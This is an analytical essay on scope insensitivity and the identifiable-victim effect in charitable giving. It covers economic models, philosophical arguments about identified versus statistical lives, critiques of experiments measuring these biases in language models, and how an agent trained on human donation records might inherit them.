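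Direct choices between groups are evidence against pure warm glow, because a donor who enjoys only the act of giving has no reason to care who benefits. Slovic reports that when Kogut and Ritov asked people to choose between helping one of the eight children and helping the other seven, 69% chose the seven. Most of them evidently placed some value on numbers, at least when they could compare the two. A model that combines warm glow with some concern for results would fit both the flat gifts and these choices. To measure the strength of each motive in a person, researchers would need to vary the number in need, the cost of helping and the money from other sources separately. They would also need many decisions from the same person, as Andreoni obtained with his 24 budgets.

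### Adding a term for an identified victim

The simplest way to represent identification is to let it multiply the donor's concern, replacing α with α(1 + δI), where I is 1 if the appeal identifies the victims and 0 otherwise. If δ is 0.2, identification raises small gifts by about 20%, whether the appeal is for one person or eight.

Researchers can estimate δ, the effect of identification, only from appeals that hold the number of people constant. The original Rokia experiment varied both: people gave $2.83 for one identified girl and $1.17 after reading about roughly 20 million unidentified people. Identification might multiply gifts by 2.4 while numbers have no effect, or identification might have no effect while β, the exponent on the number of people, is about −0.05, which produces the same gap over such a large range. Any mixture of the two would also fit.

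Kogut and Ritov varied both the number of children and whether they were identified, but the simple term doesn't fit their results either. Full details raised gifts to one child from 47 shekels to 84 and left gifts to eight children at about 44. The formula can reproduce this only if the exponent also depends on identification, with values of about −0.03 for unidentified children and −0.32 for identified ones. It then has four adjustable numbers to fit four averages, so it would fit almost any result. In the replication with 1,835 people, neither identification nor its combination with the number of children had a detectable effect, which puts δ near 0 and makes the second exponent unnecessary.

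Treating identification as either present or absent also ignores differences in how the person is identified. A photograph, a name or a draw that has already selected the person would each set I to 1. Yet in Kogut and Ritov's experiment, gifts to the single child nearly tripled when students knew the child's name as well as the age. A modeller could give each detail its own term, but would then need enough data to estimate them all.

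No fixed value of δ can reproduce both results: people gave more to one identified child when they saw the appeals separately, but most chose the group when offered both. A donor whose concern for the child was twice her concern for the group would choose the child. A modeller can let δ shrink when people compare appeals side by side. The formula then predicts behaviour in each setting, but it no longer describes a single set of values that people bring to both.

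## Whether these patterns are mistakes

Psychologists often describe scope insensitivity and the identifiable-victim effect as biases, which implies that people would give differently if they reasoned well. Some philosophers and economists disagree. Several of their arguments are good, but each applies to only some of the findings.

### If every life counts equally

*One Life Against the World*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences, argues plainly that these patterns are mistakes. He agrees that one human life has unimaginably high value, and adds that two lives have twice as much. He once turned a stranger's life around with an anonymous blog comment, and learning of it felt as good as a major scientific insight. Since saving one person probably feels as good as saving the world, he thinks we can't use the feeling to judge how much good we have done.

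In Yudkowsky's main example, two deaf children are asleep on a railway line as a train approaches. A man drags one of them clear, then stops to sip a Diet Pepsi because he has already done an unimaginably good deed. Yudkowsky thinks a philanthropist makes the same mistake by spending $10 million on a disease that afflicts a hundred people when the money is just as likely to cure one that kills 10,000. He concludes that our duty to save as many people as we can is as strong as our duty to save anyone at all.

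The example shows that the second child still matters once the first is safe, but not that the second rescue is worth as much as the first, since even a man who valued it half as much should run back. To conclude that the two rescues are worth the same, we must also assume that the value of saving someone doesn't depend on how many others are already safe. That assumption is attractive, because the second child has as much to lose as the first and was second only because of where the man was standing.

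### When people disagree with themselves

Another argument is that people's own judgments conflict. In Kogut and Ritov's research, students who saw only one appeal gave more to a single identified child than to a group of eight, but participants who had to choose between the two favoured the group. These judgments can't both be right about which appeal deserves more money.

The students who saw only one appeal didn't contradict themselves, and none of their answers was wrong on its own. But because the researchers assigned the appeals at random, the students who read about one child would probably have given less, on average, if they had read about eight.

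This argument works only when the two judgments rank the options differently. Someone who would pay $80 to save either 2,000 or 200,000 birds can still choose to save the 200,000 when both programmes cost $80. The argument therefore supports calling compassion fade a mistake, though the evidence that compassion fade occurs is weak. It has much less force against flat payments, which have strong evidence behind them. To find a contradiction in flat payments, researchers need something like Diamond's adding-up test.

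When people judge options differently separately than side by side, the inconsistency doesn't show which judgment to correct. Most researchers trust the side-by-side judgment because people have more information when they make it. But Jenni and Loewenstein's participants still preferred saving 25 people out of 25 to saving 25 from a larger group when they compared the two directly. Anyone who thinks this preference is a mistake needs a different argument, such as that all lives have equal value.

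### What a limited budget excuses

Good reasoning can't require payments to rise without limit in proportion to the number of birds, because a person who offers $80 for 2,000 birds would then have to offer $8 million for 200 million.

However, a limited budget explains only why the large offers are low. If saving 200,000 birds is worth $88 to someone, strict proportion implies an offer of 88 cents for 2,000, which she can easily afford. Her budget doesn't explain why she offers $80 instead. A defender of such offers could reply that strict proportion leads to absurd results. There are perhaps 50 billion birds in the world, and a woman who would give her last $50,000 to save them all would have to offer a fifth of a cent for 2,000. That is a good reason not to demand strict proportion, but it doesn't by itself justify offers that barely rise with the number of birds.

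The budget defence doesn't apply when people decide how to use a fixed resource that belongs to someone else. For example, the students who sent a water-purification plane to the smaller camp were not paying for it.

A related defence is that the amount people pay for a result doesn't measure how much they value it. Minding Our Way's *The value of a life* describes villagers who want to save as many of each other as they can. They still spend some time at the cinema, because it raises morale and helps them produce enough wealth to save more people. In effect they trade about two thousand hours of films for one life, but that rate depends on the village's resources, and a life is worth far more.

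In the same way, an offer of $88 doesn't show that someone thinks 200,000 birds are worth only $88. But scope tests compare offers for different numbers, and the villagers' exchange rate is the same for every life. If they give up two thousand hours of films to save one person, they should give up about twenty thousand to save ten. The example explains why payments can be low, but not why they don't rise with the number saved.

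### Whether the value of lives adds up

Some people would deny that saving twice as many lives is twice as good. Dickert and colleagues note that many economic and psychological theories assume diminishing marginal utility, in which each additional unit of a good adds less value than the one before. If this holds for saving lives, concern for each person falls as the number of people grows.

Scope insensitivity can be reasonable when people give to save animals. Someone who mainly wants pandas to survive as a species should pay more to save the last fifty than to save fifty out of 100,000. If respondents to the bird survey cared about the survival of the flocks rather than about each bird, they had little reason to pay much more to save a larger number.

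The argument is much weaker for people. A fourth pair of shoes adds little for someone who already owns three, but a fourth refugee's life is worth as much to him whether or not three others survive. We might also value the survival of his community, but that would make the last lives in a disaster count for more, as in Slovic's upward-bending curve, so it doesn't support a curve that flattens.

The philosopher John Taurek went further and denied that we should always save the larger number. As Sanders summarizes the argument, we should flip a coin even between one person and ten billion, unless we have a special reason to care more about one side. The coin gives everyone an equal chance to live. On this view, it is not a mistake to give the same amount for one child as for eight. It is still a mistake to give less for eight, or to prefer saving 4,500 people in a small camp to saving 4,500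 in a large one. Most of Kogut and Ritov's participants seem to reject Taurek's view, since they chose to help seven children over one.

Yudkowsky mentions the defence that rescuing the whole world shows great virtue, but hardly billions of times more than rescuing one person does. This may be true of how much praise people deserve. It could also explain why a donor feels she has done her part after giving $10, but it doesn't help her decide which of two programmes should get the money.

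### One trapped miner or a hundred at risk

The debate about identified victims is mostly separate from the one about numbers. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) describes a greater inclination to help people identified as being at high risk of great harm than people who will suffer similar harm but have not yet been identified. This description combines knowing who is in danger with that person's risk being high. Most philosophical defences of the effect depend on the high risk.

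In *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson imagines a mine that has collapsed on one miner, who will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer and lower the risk of death for each of 100 other miners by about one percentage point. Either choice saves about one life on average.

The bioethicists Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler discussed a similar choice, between treating people with AIDS and preventing new infections. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018) reports their argument that statistical and identified lives "all have the same equal worth", and that a limited budget should therefore go to prevention if that saves more people. The philosopher Johann Frick disputes this in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*.

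Frick's argument starts from contractualism, the view that an action is right only if we can justify it to each person affected. Each person's complaint counts separately, so many small complaints can't add up to outweigh one large one. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) sets out Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. The table gives the prospects of the worst-placed child on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0, assuming that life with a paralysed leg is worth 8.

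| Vaccine | What happens | Expected deaths | Worst prospects before vaccination | Worst result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child lives with one paralysed leg | 0 | 8 | Paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 0.1% risk of death and is otherwise unharmed | 1,000 | 9.99 | Death |
| 3 | It fails for 1,000 known children and fully protects the rest | 1,000 | 0 | Death |

Frick compares prospects before vaccination, an approach called ex ante contractualism. He prefers the second vaccine to the first and the first to the third. We can tell every child who receives the second vaccine that we did what was best for them given what we knew, but we can't say this to the thousand children we know the third will fail. Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, supports the second vaccine on similar grounds. He argues that we may act in one person's expected interests, and that many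 such acts can together make up an act towards a group.

In the mine case, Frick's approach favours the rescue because the trapped miner stands to lose his life, while each of the others stands to lose a one-point improvement in his chance of survival.

### The statistical victim is also someone

The obvious reply is that real children will die if we use the second vaccine, and each will lose as much as a child whom the third fails to protect. Similarly, if we never make the mine safer, we should expect another miner to be trapped.

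Rüger tests whether our ignorance of the victim can matter by imagining a villain with 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one ordinary and 25 bulletproof. We must let him shoot at either the ordinary box or the other 25. If he shoots at the ordinary box, he will kill Zeta, the woman inside. If he shoots at the others, the hostages in them will survive, but flying glass will disfigure them and reduce each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. A contractualist has to save Zeta, because nobody else's complaint is nearly as strong as hers.

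Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and nobody knows who is in the ordinary one. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of dying, so their expected well-being is about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is about 9.52. On Frick's approach, we should therefore let him kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what we ought to do, and this is a serious problem for Frick.

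But an ex post contractualist, who judges by the worst result for any one person, must choose the first vaccine and paralyse a leg of every child. Żuradzki points out that this view also seems to rule out ordinary vaccines against non-fatal childhood diseases, since a vaccine given to millions may kill someone. We can avoid this problem by letting benefits to many people outweigh a harm to one, as we do when we add up lives, but contractualists resist that step.

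### How much extra a concentrated risk could justify

Even if the trapped miner has a stronger claim, we still have to decide how many other lives we would give up to save him. Suppose the safety work would instead lower the risk for ten million miners by ten percentage points each, saving a million lives on average. Frick accepts that the number of lives saved can then outweigh the miner's claim, but gives no rule for when it does. The philosopher Norman Daniels defends some priority for concentrated risk in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), but later wrote that this priority may matter only when the options are otherwise equal.

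Stefánsson proposes a middle position, in which raising a person's chance of survival usually matters more when that chance is low. He doesn't commit to a formula, but one illustration is to value a chance p at √p. Rescuing the trapped miner raises his chance from 0 to 1, a gain of 1. Raising another miner's chance from 98% to 99% is worth about 0.005, so doing it for 100 miners is worth about 0.5. The rescue is worth more unless the safety work protects at least about 200 miners, which would save two lives on average. In the case with ten million miners, the safety work is worth far more.

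Under this formula, the trapped miner has less priority when everyone is in danger. If the other miners' chances rise from 50% to 51%, the gain for 100 of them is about 0.7. Stefánsson thinks this lower priority is right, and that poor countries with high death rates have less reason than rich ones to favour identified patients over prevention.

His view depends on chances having value in themselves. Żuradzki quotes Hare's objection that people who die are not significantly better off for having had a high chance of living. This is a strong objection, since the miners care about their chances mainly because they want to live.

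Hare defends a narrower priority for identified people in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012). After a vaccination campaign, there may be no fact about which people would have died without it. Hare argues that we have then done something slightly good for many people, and that, other things being equal, we should instead do something very good for one person. But he also holds that we have a stronger obligation to help two statistical people than one identified person, so his argument rarely matters in practice.

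### Names, photographs and draws

None of these arguments supports giving more because of a name or a photograph. The sick child in Kogut and Ritov's experiment faced the same danger whether students knew only the child's age or also saw a name and picture, so concentrated risk can't justify the increase from 26 shekels to 84. It also gives no reason to favour Rokia over the millions in the famine statistics, many of whom faced hunger as severe as hers. Żuradzki argues that knowing someone's surname or ID number gives us no moral reason to help them over someone else, and asks whether seeing a face should count for more than seeing a finger.

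Concern for people with poor chances can even favour unidentified victims. Żuradzki imagines five men who will all die without help. We can save Anthony for certain, or save one of the other four without knowing which. Daniels's reasoning favours the second option, because it gives four men a 25% chance each instead of giving one man a 100% chance. If extended to small sums of money, this reasoning also supports giving more before a recipient has been drawn, when every loser still has a chance. Small and Loewenstein's participants instead gave more after the recipient had been drawn.

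Concentrated risk might, however, justify preferring the smaller refugee camp. If we don't know which refugees the water will save, saving 4,500 lives raises each person's chance of survival by about 41 percentage points in a camp of 11,000 and by less than 2 points in a camp of 250,000. On Frick's approach, which supports rescuing the miner, people in the small camp then have the stronger claims. The square-root version of Stefánsson's view also supports rescuing the miner, but it favours the large camp if everyone starts with the same chance, because it gives more weight to spreading chances among people who have little.

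The philosopher Michael Slote bases morality on empathy, which responds more to what is present and definite. His view could defend giving more to a victim shown in a photograph. Stefánsson objects that some people may arouse no empathy in anyone, though their lives matter as much as other people's. If empathy decided who should get help, a charity could give one of eight equally sick children a stronger claim to treatment just by printing her picture.

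## Experiments on language models

A language model learns to continue text from sources that include charity appeals, news reports and psychology papers. Developers then train most models further to follow requests, often using human ratings. Researchers have recently given these instruction-tuned models some of the letters and questions that psychologists gave to people. A model gives up no money when it answers "$5", so its answers are at best comparable to the hypothetical gifts in surveys.

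### Rokia's letter and 16 models

Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, reports ten experiments on 16 models from nine companies, with 51,955 usable answers. In most of the experiments, Raiyan told the model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could give any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. The model then read either the famine statistics from the 2007 experiments or the letter about Rokia, without her photograph. Some versions reworded the statistics or replaced Rokia with another child.

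In the first experiment, the models gave an average of $4.06 for an identified child and $3.79 after reading the statistics, an effect size (d) of 0.22. Raiyan concludes that the effect is about twice as large in models as in people, since Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis of human experiments found an average of about 0.1. Individual models differed widely, as this selection shows.

| Model | Developer | Identified child | Famine statistics | d |
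|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | Meta | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | Meta | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

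Nine of the 16 models gave more to the identified child, five gave more after the statistics, and two gave the full $5 every time. Three others gave the full $5 to every identified child, so the $5 limit may have hidden larger differences.

As in the human experiments, only Rokia's letter explains what the money will do, so a larger gift to her isn't clearly a bias.

Another of Raiyan's experiments suggests that the story matters more than identifying details. Adding an age to "a child" raised the average gift by 38 cents. Adding the child's sex, name and home town then lowered it to $3.27, and only a full life story brought it back up to $3.62. In an experiment that compared similar life stories with statistics about sick children, the gap in average gifts grew to about a dollar (d between 1.0 and 1.3). The models gave $4.08 to a girl from Appalachia and $3.80 to a girl from Mali, but only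 $2.80 to $2.88 after the statistics. However, the girl's life was also in danger in these stories, so they described a more urgent need as well as a particular person.

### How many separate answers there are

Raiyan collected answers at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The first experiment collected 3,726 answers. The 876 at temperature zero give a d of 0.24, and the 2,850 at the higher temperature give 0.10. The average of the two, weighted by the number of answers, is about 0.13, well below the headline figure of 0.22 and close to the human average.

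The headline figure seems to come from about half of the data. Raiyan's tables for individual models add up to 1,823 answers, and a d of 0.22 from that many answers gives the reported p-value of two in a million. With all 3,726 answers, the p-value would be far smaller.

Many of these answers also appear to be copies of one another. At the higher temperature, most models read each of five versions of a letter ten times. The average of 50 separate answers could be any multiple of 2 cents, but 29 of the 30 averages in the table are multiples of 20 cents. We would expect this if a model gave the same answer each time it read the same version. For example, suppose GPT-5.2 gave $3 for all five versions of the letter about a child, and $3, $3, $4, $5 and $5 for the five versions of the statistics. Repeating each answer ten times reproduces the published averages and effect size exactly. If each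 answer is counted only once, the difference between the two letters has a p-value of about 0.06.

The most extreme results are unstable, as expected with so few separate answers. GPT-5.2 gave more to the identified child at temperature zero (d = 0.44) but more in response to the statistics at the higher temperature (d = −1.57). GPT-OSS-120B showed the reverse pattern (d = −0.39 and d = 2.64). Kimi K2.5 had the largest effect but produced only 35 usable answers, and its gap at temperature zero was just 17 cents.

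Raiyan concludes that models specialized in reasoning and some of the most advanced models reverse the effect, giving GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 as examples, but none of the three favoured the statistics at both temperatures. The experiment shows that some models respond very differently to the two letters, but it gives little reason to expect the same of models in general. If each of the 16 models counts once, the average d is 0.37 (p ≈ 0.08).

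### More victims, smaller gifts

In the experiment on numbers, the models read about as few as one or as many as three million hungry children in Mali. The average gift fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million. This decline corresponds to a power curve with an exponent of about −0.02. The curve for the bird survey was just as flat but sloped upward.

Raiyan calls this psychophysical numbing, but it is closer to compassion fade, because gifts get smaller as the number of children in need rises. The prompts varied only that number, so it is surprising that gifts fell instead of staying level, especially since the large experiments on people found no fall.

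However, the lone child in Raiyan's sample prompt is "Amara, aged 6", while the 100,000 children have no names. Some of the fall in gifts may come from no longer identifying a child rather than from the larger number. The number of children also explained only about 6% of the variation in gifts, though it explained a third for Llama 3 70B and none for two other models. When the prompt added that 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium, gifts were somewhat larger, but they still fell as the number of children grew.

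Another experiment adapted Kogut and Ritov's appeal for one sick child or eight. When the appeal included full life stories, one child received $3.60 and eight received $3.59, which Raiyan calls perfect quantity neglect. But Raiyan's prompts, unlike Kogut and Ritov's, gave no total cost for saving the children, so equal gifts may be reasonable.

Without details about the children, a group of eight received less than a single child ($3.13 against $3.33), which is harder to justify. Identifying the children therefore raised gifts slightly more for the group than for the single child, the opposite of the singularity effect.

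The models also rated their distress and sympathy. Distress ratings accounted for about 27% of the effect of identification, and ratings of sympathy and compassion for about 6%. Raiyan sees a parallel with Kogut and Ritov's students, who felt the most distress over the single identified child. But the models had to state their donation before their ratings in the same reply. A model that has just written a large donation is likely to continue with ratings that fit it, so the ratings can't show what produced the donation.

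### Sums of money rated alone and together

A model that reads about only one group of victims has nothing to compare the group's size with. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested how much the lack of a comparison matters, using sums of money instead of victims. They asked models how they would feel about winning or losing between 20p and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy), and fitted a power curve to the ratings.

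When nine instruction-tuned models rated each sum in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. Multiplying the sum by sixty raises the rating by 4% at an exponent of 0.01 and makes it about 4.5 times as high at 0.37. Marks and Vollberg compare these exponents with a standard estimate of 0.88, which is much higher but comes from people's choices rather than ratings of feelings.

Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the sums together in one prompt. Their exponents rose from 0.16–0.20 to 0.87–0.98, so their ratings became nearly proportional to the money. The change could partly be due to the format, because a model that writes a list of ratings for a list of sums may spread them across the scale. Marks and Vollberg therefore included a third version, in which the models rated one sum at a time but could see their earlier ratings. This gave exponents of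 0.34–0.56, which suggests that comparison itself affects the ratings. All three versions gave the same pattern when the question was about percentage changes in a stock's price.

The models' choices were also more sensitive to amounts than their separate ratings were. When Marks and Vollberg offered a choice between a gamble and a sure sum, five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure sum, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. People similarly tend to be more sensitive to amounts when they compare options (joint evaluation) than when they judge each one alone (separate evaluation). Separate ratings that stay flat as the amount changes therefore don't show that a model will ignore amounts when it has to choose.

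These results are about small sums of money and may not carry over to lives. But they suggest a simple improvement to Raiyan's experiment on numbers, which is to show a model several groups before asking how much it would give to each.

### Asking a model to reason or compare

People who thought carefully before giving usually gave less to an identified victim and no more to anyone else. Raiyan tested whether models would do the same by telling them to think step by step about different things before answering.

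| What the model had to think about | Identified child | Famine statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| The situation, the gift's impact and the best use of the money | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| The victims' feelings and daily suffering | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

The first kind of reasoning widened the gap. Raiyan suggests that each sentence a model writes about the child builds on the emotion of the one before, but did not analyse the reasoning to check. A simpler explanation is that the instruction asked about the impact of the donation, and only the child's letter explains what the donation will do. A model that reasons well from the letters could therefore give more to the child.

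The instruction to think about lives saved per dollar, which Raiyan calls utilitarian, removed the gap between gifts to the identified child and gifts after the statistics. The exercises in the human experiments lowered gifts to the identified child, but this instruction raised them by 15 cents and raised gifts after the statistics by 40 cents. Raiyan recommends such instructions to organizations that use models to allocate aid. That may be good advice, but the result mostly shows that the models followed an instruction about what to value. Equal gifts are also not necessarily the right answer, because neither letter gives the cost of saving a life.

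The models favored Rokia more when they compared the appeals side by side, although Raiyan also lists comparison as a remedy. When they read the appeals separately, they gave Rokia 16 cents more. When they could divide $5 between Rokia, a general fund for the millions affected and themselves, they gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28, a gap of $1.19. Raiyan bases the claim that comparison halves the effect on the average in the combined version and the average for an identified child alone, which leaves out the difference between Rokia and the fund.

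This also differs from what people did when they had to choose between one sick child and a group, since most chose the group. But the models had a different task, because they could split the money and the alternative to Rokia was a fund, not a few other children. Comparing options may help a model judge numbers when only the number changes, as in Marks and Vollberg's experiment, but do little when only one option has a story.

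Teaching about the identifiable-victim effect affected models differently from people. The lesson had lowered people's gifts to Rokia, the identified child. When Raiyan gave models the same lesson, gifts to the identified child stayed the same, and gifts in response to statistics fell by 18 cents. Raiyan nevertheless describes this as closely replicating the human result. Another version told the models that favouring identifiable victims is irrational and that they should be consistent, but they still gave more to the identified child (d = 0.27).

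The effect of a warm-up task was the closest match with the human experiments. Models gave an identified child $3.35 after naming the feelings that words such as "baby" produced, and $2.84 after solving arithmetic problems. The choice of task made little difference to how much they gave after reading statistics. Like the original human experiment, this one had no comparison group without a warm-up task.

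### A story the models may already know

Rokia's letter is famous among psychologists and fundraisers, and many books and articles retell the experiment. The training data of a model trained on internet text therefore very probably includes the finding that people give more to Rokia than to millions of people in need. A model prompted with the same letter may be repeating that finding, in which case its answer would be weak evidence of how it would divide a real budget.

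The instructions make it more likely that the models were reproducing published findings about people. In nine of the ten experiments, Raiyan told the models that they were participants in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model that follows this instruction should give the answer it expects from a person. If it has learned from published research that people favour Rokia, then by giving her more it accurately reproduces that finding rather than expressing a preference of its own.

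Raiyan reports that 94.5% of models could identify and define the effect, which would seem to support this explanation. But Raiyan asked the models only whether they were aware of the effect, yes or no, and whether this had influenced their answers, so a model could say yes without being able to define the effect. The 94.5% must also be a share of answers rather than of models, since there were only 16 models. Most of them could probably still have given a definition, because the effect is in many textbooks.

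However, the known-story explanation doesn't fit all the results. If the models had been repeating the published findings in detail, they would have given less to Rokia after the lesson and favoured one identified child over eight, but they did neither. They may have learned the general idea that a child with a story gets more, without learning the results of particular experiments.

Researchers could test this by asking the same model two questions, how much people would give and how much of a budget it would itself allocate. If the two answers always match, the experiment is probably measuring what the model knows about people. They should also use appeals written from scratch, because Raiyan's letters about other children follow Rokia's too closely to help much here. The first experiment included prompts without the instruction to answer as a person would, but Raiyan doesn't report their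 results separately. Publishing that comparison would require no new experiments, and it would be one of the most useful in the study.

### What further training changes

Raiyan argues that training on human ratings strengthens the effect, because people reward answers that sound caring. The main evidence is that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B has a d of 1.38, while the base version has 0.47. The two are much closer in dollars, as the tuned model gave the identified child 99 cents more and the base model 86 cents more. The tuned model has a larger d mainly because its answers varied less, since it gave every identified child the full $5. It might have given more without the $5 limit, but the figures don't show that further training widened the gap by much.

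Raiyan acknowledges that the two versions may differ in other ways, such as the data used to train them. The smaller pair of Llama models can't settle the question because the tuned version always gave $5 and the base version often failed to answer in the required format.

There is better evidence that further training can produce other biases. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how a range of models and 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in problems that set self-interest against the common good, and they more often endorsed doing nothing in moral dilemmas. A second study found that most models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question.

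Cheung and colleagues then compared versions of one model, Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, while the version without this training did not. Neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. The comparison shows that a model can acquire a bias from training meant to make it more helpful, but it involves only one family of models, and the biases concern action and wording, not victims.

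The flat ratings of money seem to have a different source. Marks and Vollberg also tested a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and found an exponent of about 0.07. Weak sensitivity to amounts can therefore exist before any training on human ratings, though they tested only one base model and used slightly different prompts.

Some apparent moral preferences are responses to the format of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, followed up the bias towards "no" by testing ten newer models on 20 dilemmas over 1.35 million trials. Huang separately varied the wording of the question, the order of the options and their labels. The largest biases came almost entirely from the answer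 words and their position. Without its reasoning mode, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased towards the word "no" and, to a lesser extent, towards whichever option came last.

Numerical ratings were much more consistent than yes-or-no answers in Huang's study. This is mildly reassuring about Raiyan's experiments, which asked for a sum between $0 and $5. The answer format was the same for both letters, so a general tendency to give high or low numbers would affect both, though it could still hide a difference between them if it made every answer $5.

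Raiyan's results describe models available in March and April 2026, and developers have since released newer ones. Huang tested two of these, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and found that newer models were not reliably less biased. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting, but with reasoning switched off, the answer word, its position and its label all influenced the model. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on the usual test, which rewords the question, but it had the strongest preference for affirmative verdicts of any model tested.

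Larger models are not reliably less sensitive to context either. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was about three times as sensitive to context in its choices as the 4-billion-parameter version. Among Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, the two largest were less sensitive than the two smallest. We therefore can't predict from a model's size or release date whether it will favour an identified child, and each new model needs its own test.

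## What an artificial agent fitted to human helping data would learn

The models in Raiyan's experiments learned their patterns of giving from general text and later training. A developer could also train an agent directly on records of human helping, for example to divide a charity's budget among many appeals. Suppose 1,000 people each read one appeal and decide what to give. They give $10 on average whether the appeal describes one unnamed person or a hundred, and $11 if it describes one person by name. A developer can turn such records into an agent in three main ways, and the resulting agents can spend the same budget very differently.

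### From a gift to an objective

The simplest method is imitation, in which the developer trains the agent to predict the gift each appeal received. Given a new appeal, the agent offers about $10, or $11 if the appeal names the person. It reproduces human habits at roughly their original strength and has no objective that concerns the people in need. This becomes a problem when the agent has to do something the donors never did, such as divide $1 million among 50 appeals. The developer could rank the appeals by predicted gift, but that would treat a forecast of what people give as a measure of who should get help.

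Researchers often prefer to infer people's goals and have the agent pursue them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the usual reasons: the agent may have to outperform people, work in new settings or be easy to interpret.

A developer could do this by fitting a utility function in which the donor values her own money and also gives the people in the appeal an altruism weight, which can depend on how many there are and whether they are named. The developer then finds the weights that best predict the gifts. With these records, the number of people would make no difference to the altruism weight, and a name would multiply it by about 1.1. The developer then removes the term for the donor's own money, since the agent has none, and has the agent maximise the rest.

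The third method is reward learning from ratings. People rate decisions that the agent proposes, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the agent to make decisions that the reward model scores highly. If raters see one proposal at a time, they may give six out of seven both to a plan that saves 2,000 people and to one that saves 200,000. The reward model would then learn to score the plans equally, and training would not favor the larger one. Training would, however, favor projects with a name and a story if these raise the score even slightly. Raiyan tested finished language models and not the reward models used to train them, so we can't tell from those experiments whether ratings had this effect.

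Maximising can also magnify a small preference. The donors gave $10 to an unnamed person and 10% more to a named one. An agent that puts its whole budget where the fitted value is highest would give everything to the named person. If the value of each appeal grows with the logarithm of the money it receives, the agent divides $1,000 in proportion to the weights, giving $524 to the named person and $476 to the unnamed one. The donors' records may not show which formula is right, because no donor had to divide a budget.

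### One named person or many unnamed ones

To see how the two patterns interact, let the fitted value of helping n people be n^β, multiplied by e^γ if the victim has a name. With γ = 0.1, a name adds about 10.5%. The agent prefers n unnamed people to one named person when

n^β > e^γ, or n > e^(γ/β)

With β = 0.02, as in the bird survey, the threshold is e^5, or about 148 people. With β = 0.9 it is 1.12, so two people are enough. The table shows the smallest unnamed group that the agent prefers to one named person.

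| β | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 149 | 22,027 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A name therefore matters a great deal only if the agent is almost indifferent to the number of people. The threshold is also very sensitive to β when β is small. The bird survey's exponent of 0.05 for the larger flocks would lower it from 148 people to seven. With the slightly negative exponent for the smaller flocks, no group would be large enough to outweigh the named person. The figure of 148 illustrates how the formula works and does not predict what a real agent would do.

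The replications suggest that γ is about 0, so the agent would have no preference for a named person. The largest difference compatible with Maier and colleagues' replication corresponds to a γ of roughly 0.1. An agent fitted to the original experiments would be very different. In Kogut and Ritov's first experiment, full details about a single child raised gifts enough to make γ about 0.58. With β at 0.02, the agent would favor that one child over more unnamed people than are alive today.

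Setting γ to 0 doesn't fix the agent's insensitivity to numbers. With β = 0.02, it values larger groups only slightly more than smaller ones, so small differences in other factors can reverse the ranking. It would choose saving one person for certain over an 85% chance of saving 1,000. If it adds up the values of separate projects, it would also choose two projects that help one person each (total value 2) over one that helps a million (value 1.32). A charity could then nearly double its score by splitting one appeal for 100 people into two appeals for 50 each.

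### Why gifts to single appeals are poor evidence

A donor with $10 faces a different decision from an agent that controls a whole budget. The donor has no reason to give more because more children are hungry, but the agent may have to choose between a programme that feeds ten children and one that feeds thousands. Fitting the agent to the donor's gifts would teach it that the two programmes are worth the same, though the donor never compared them.

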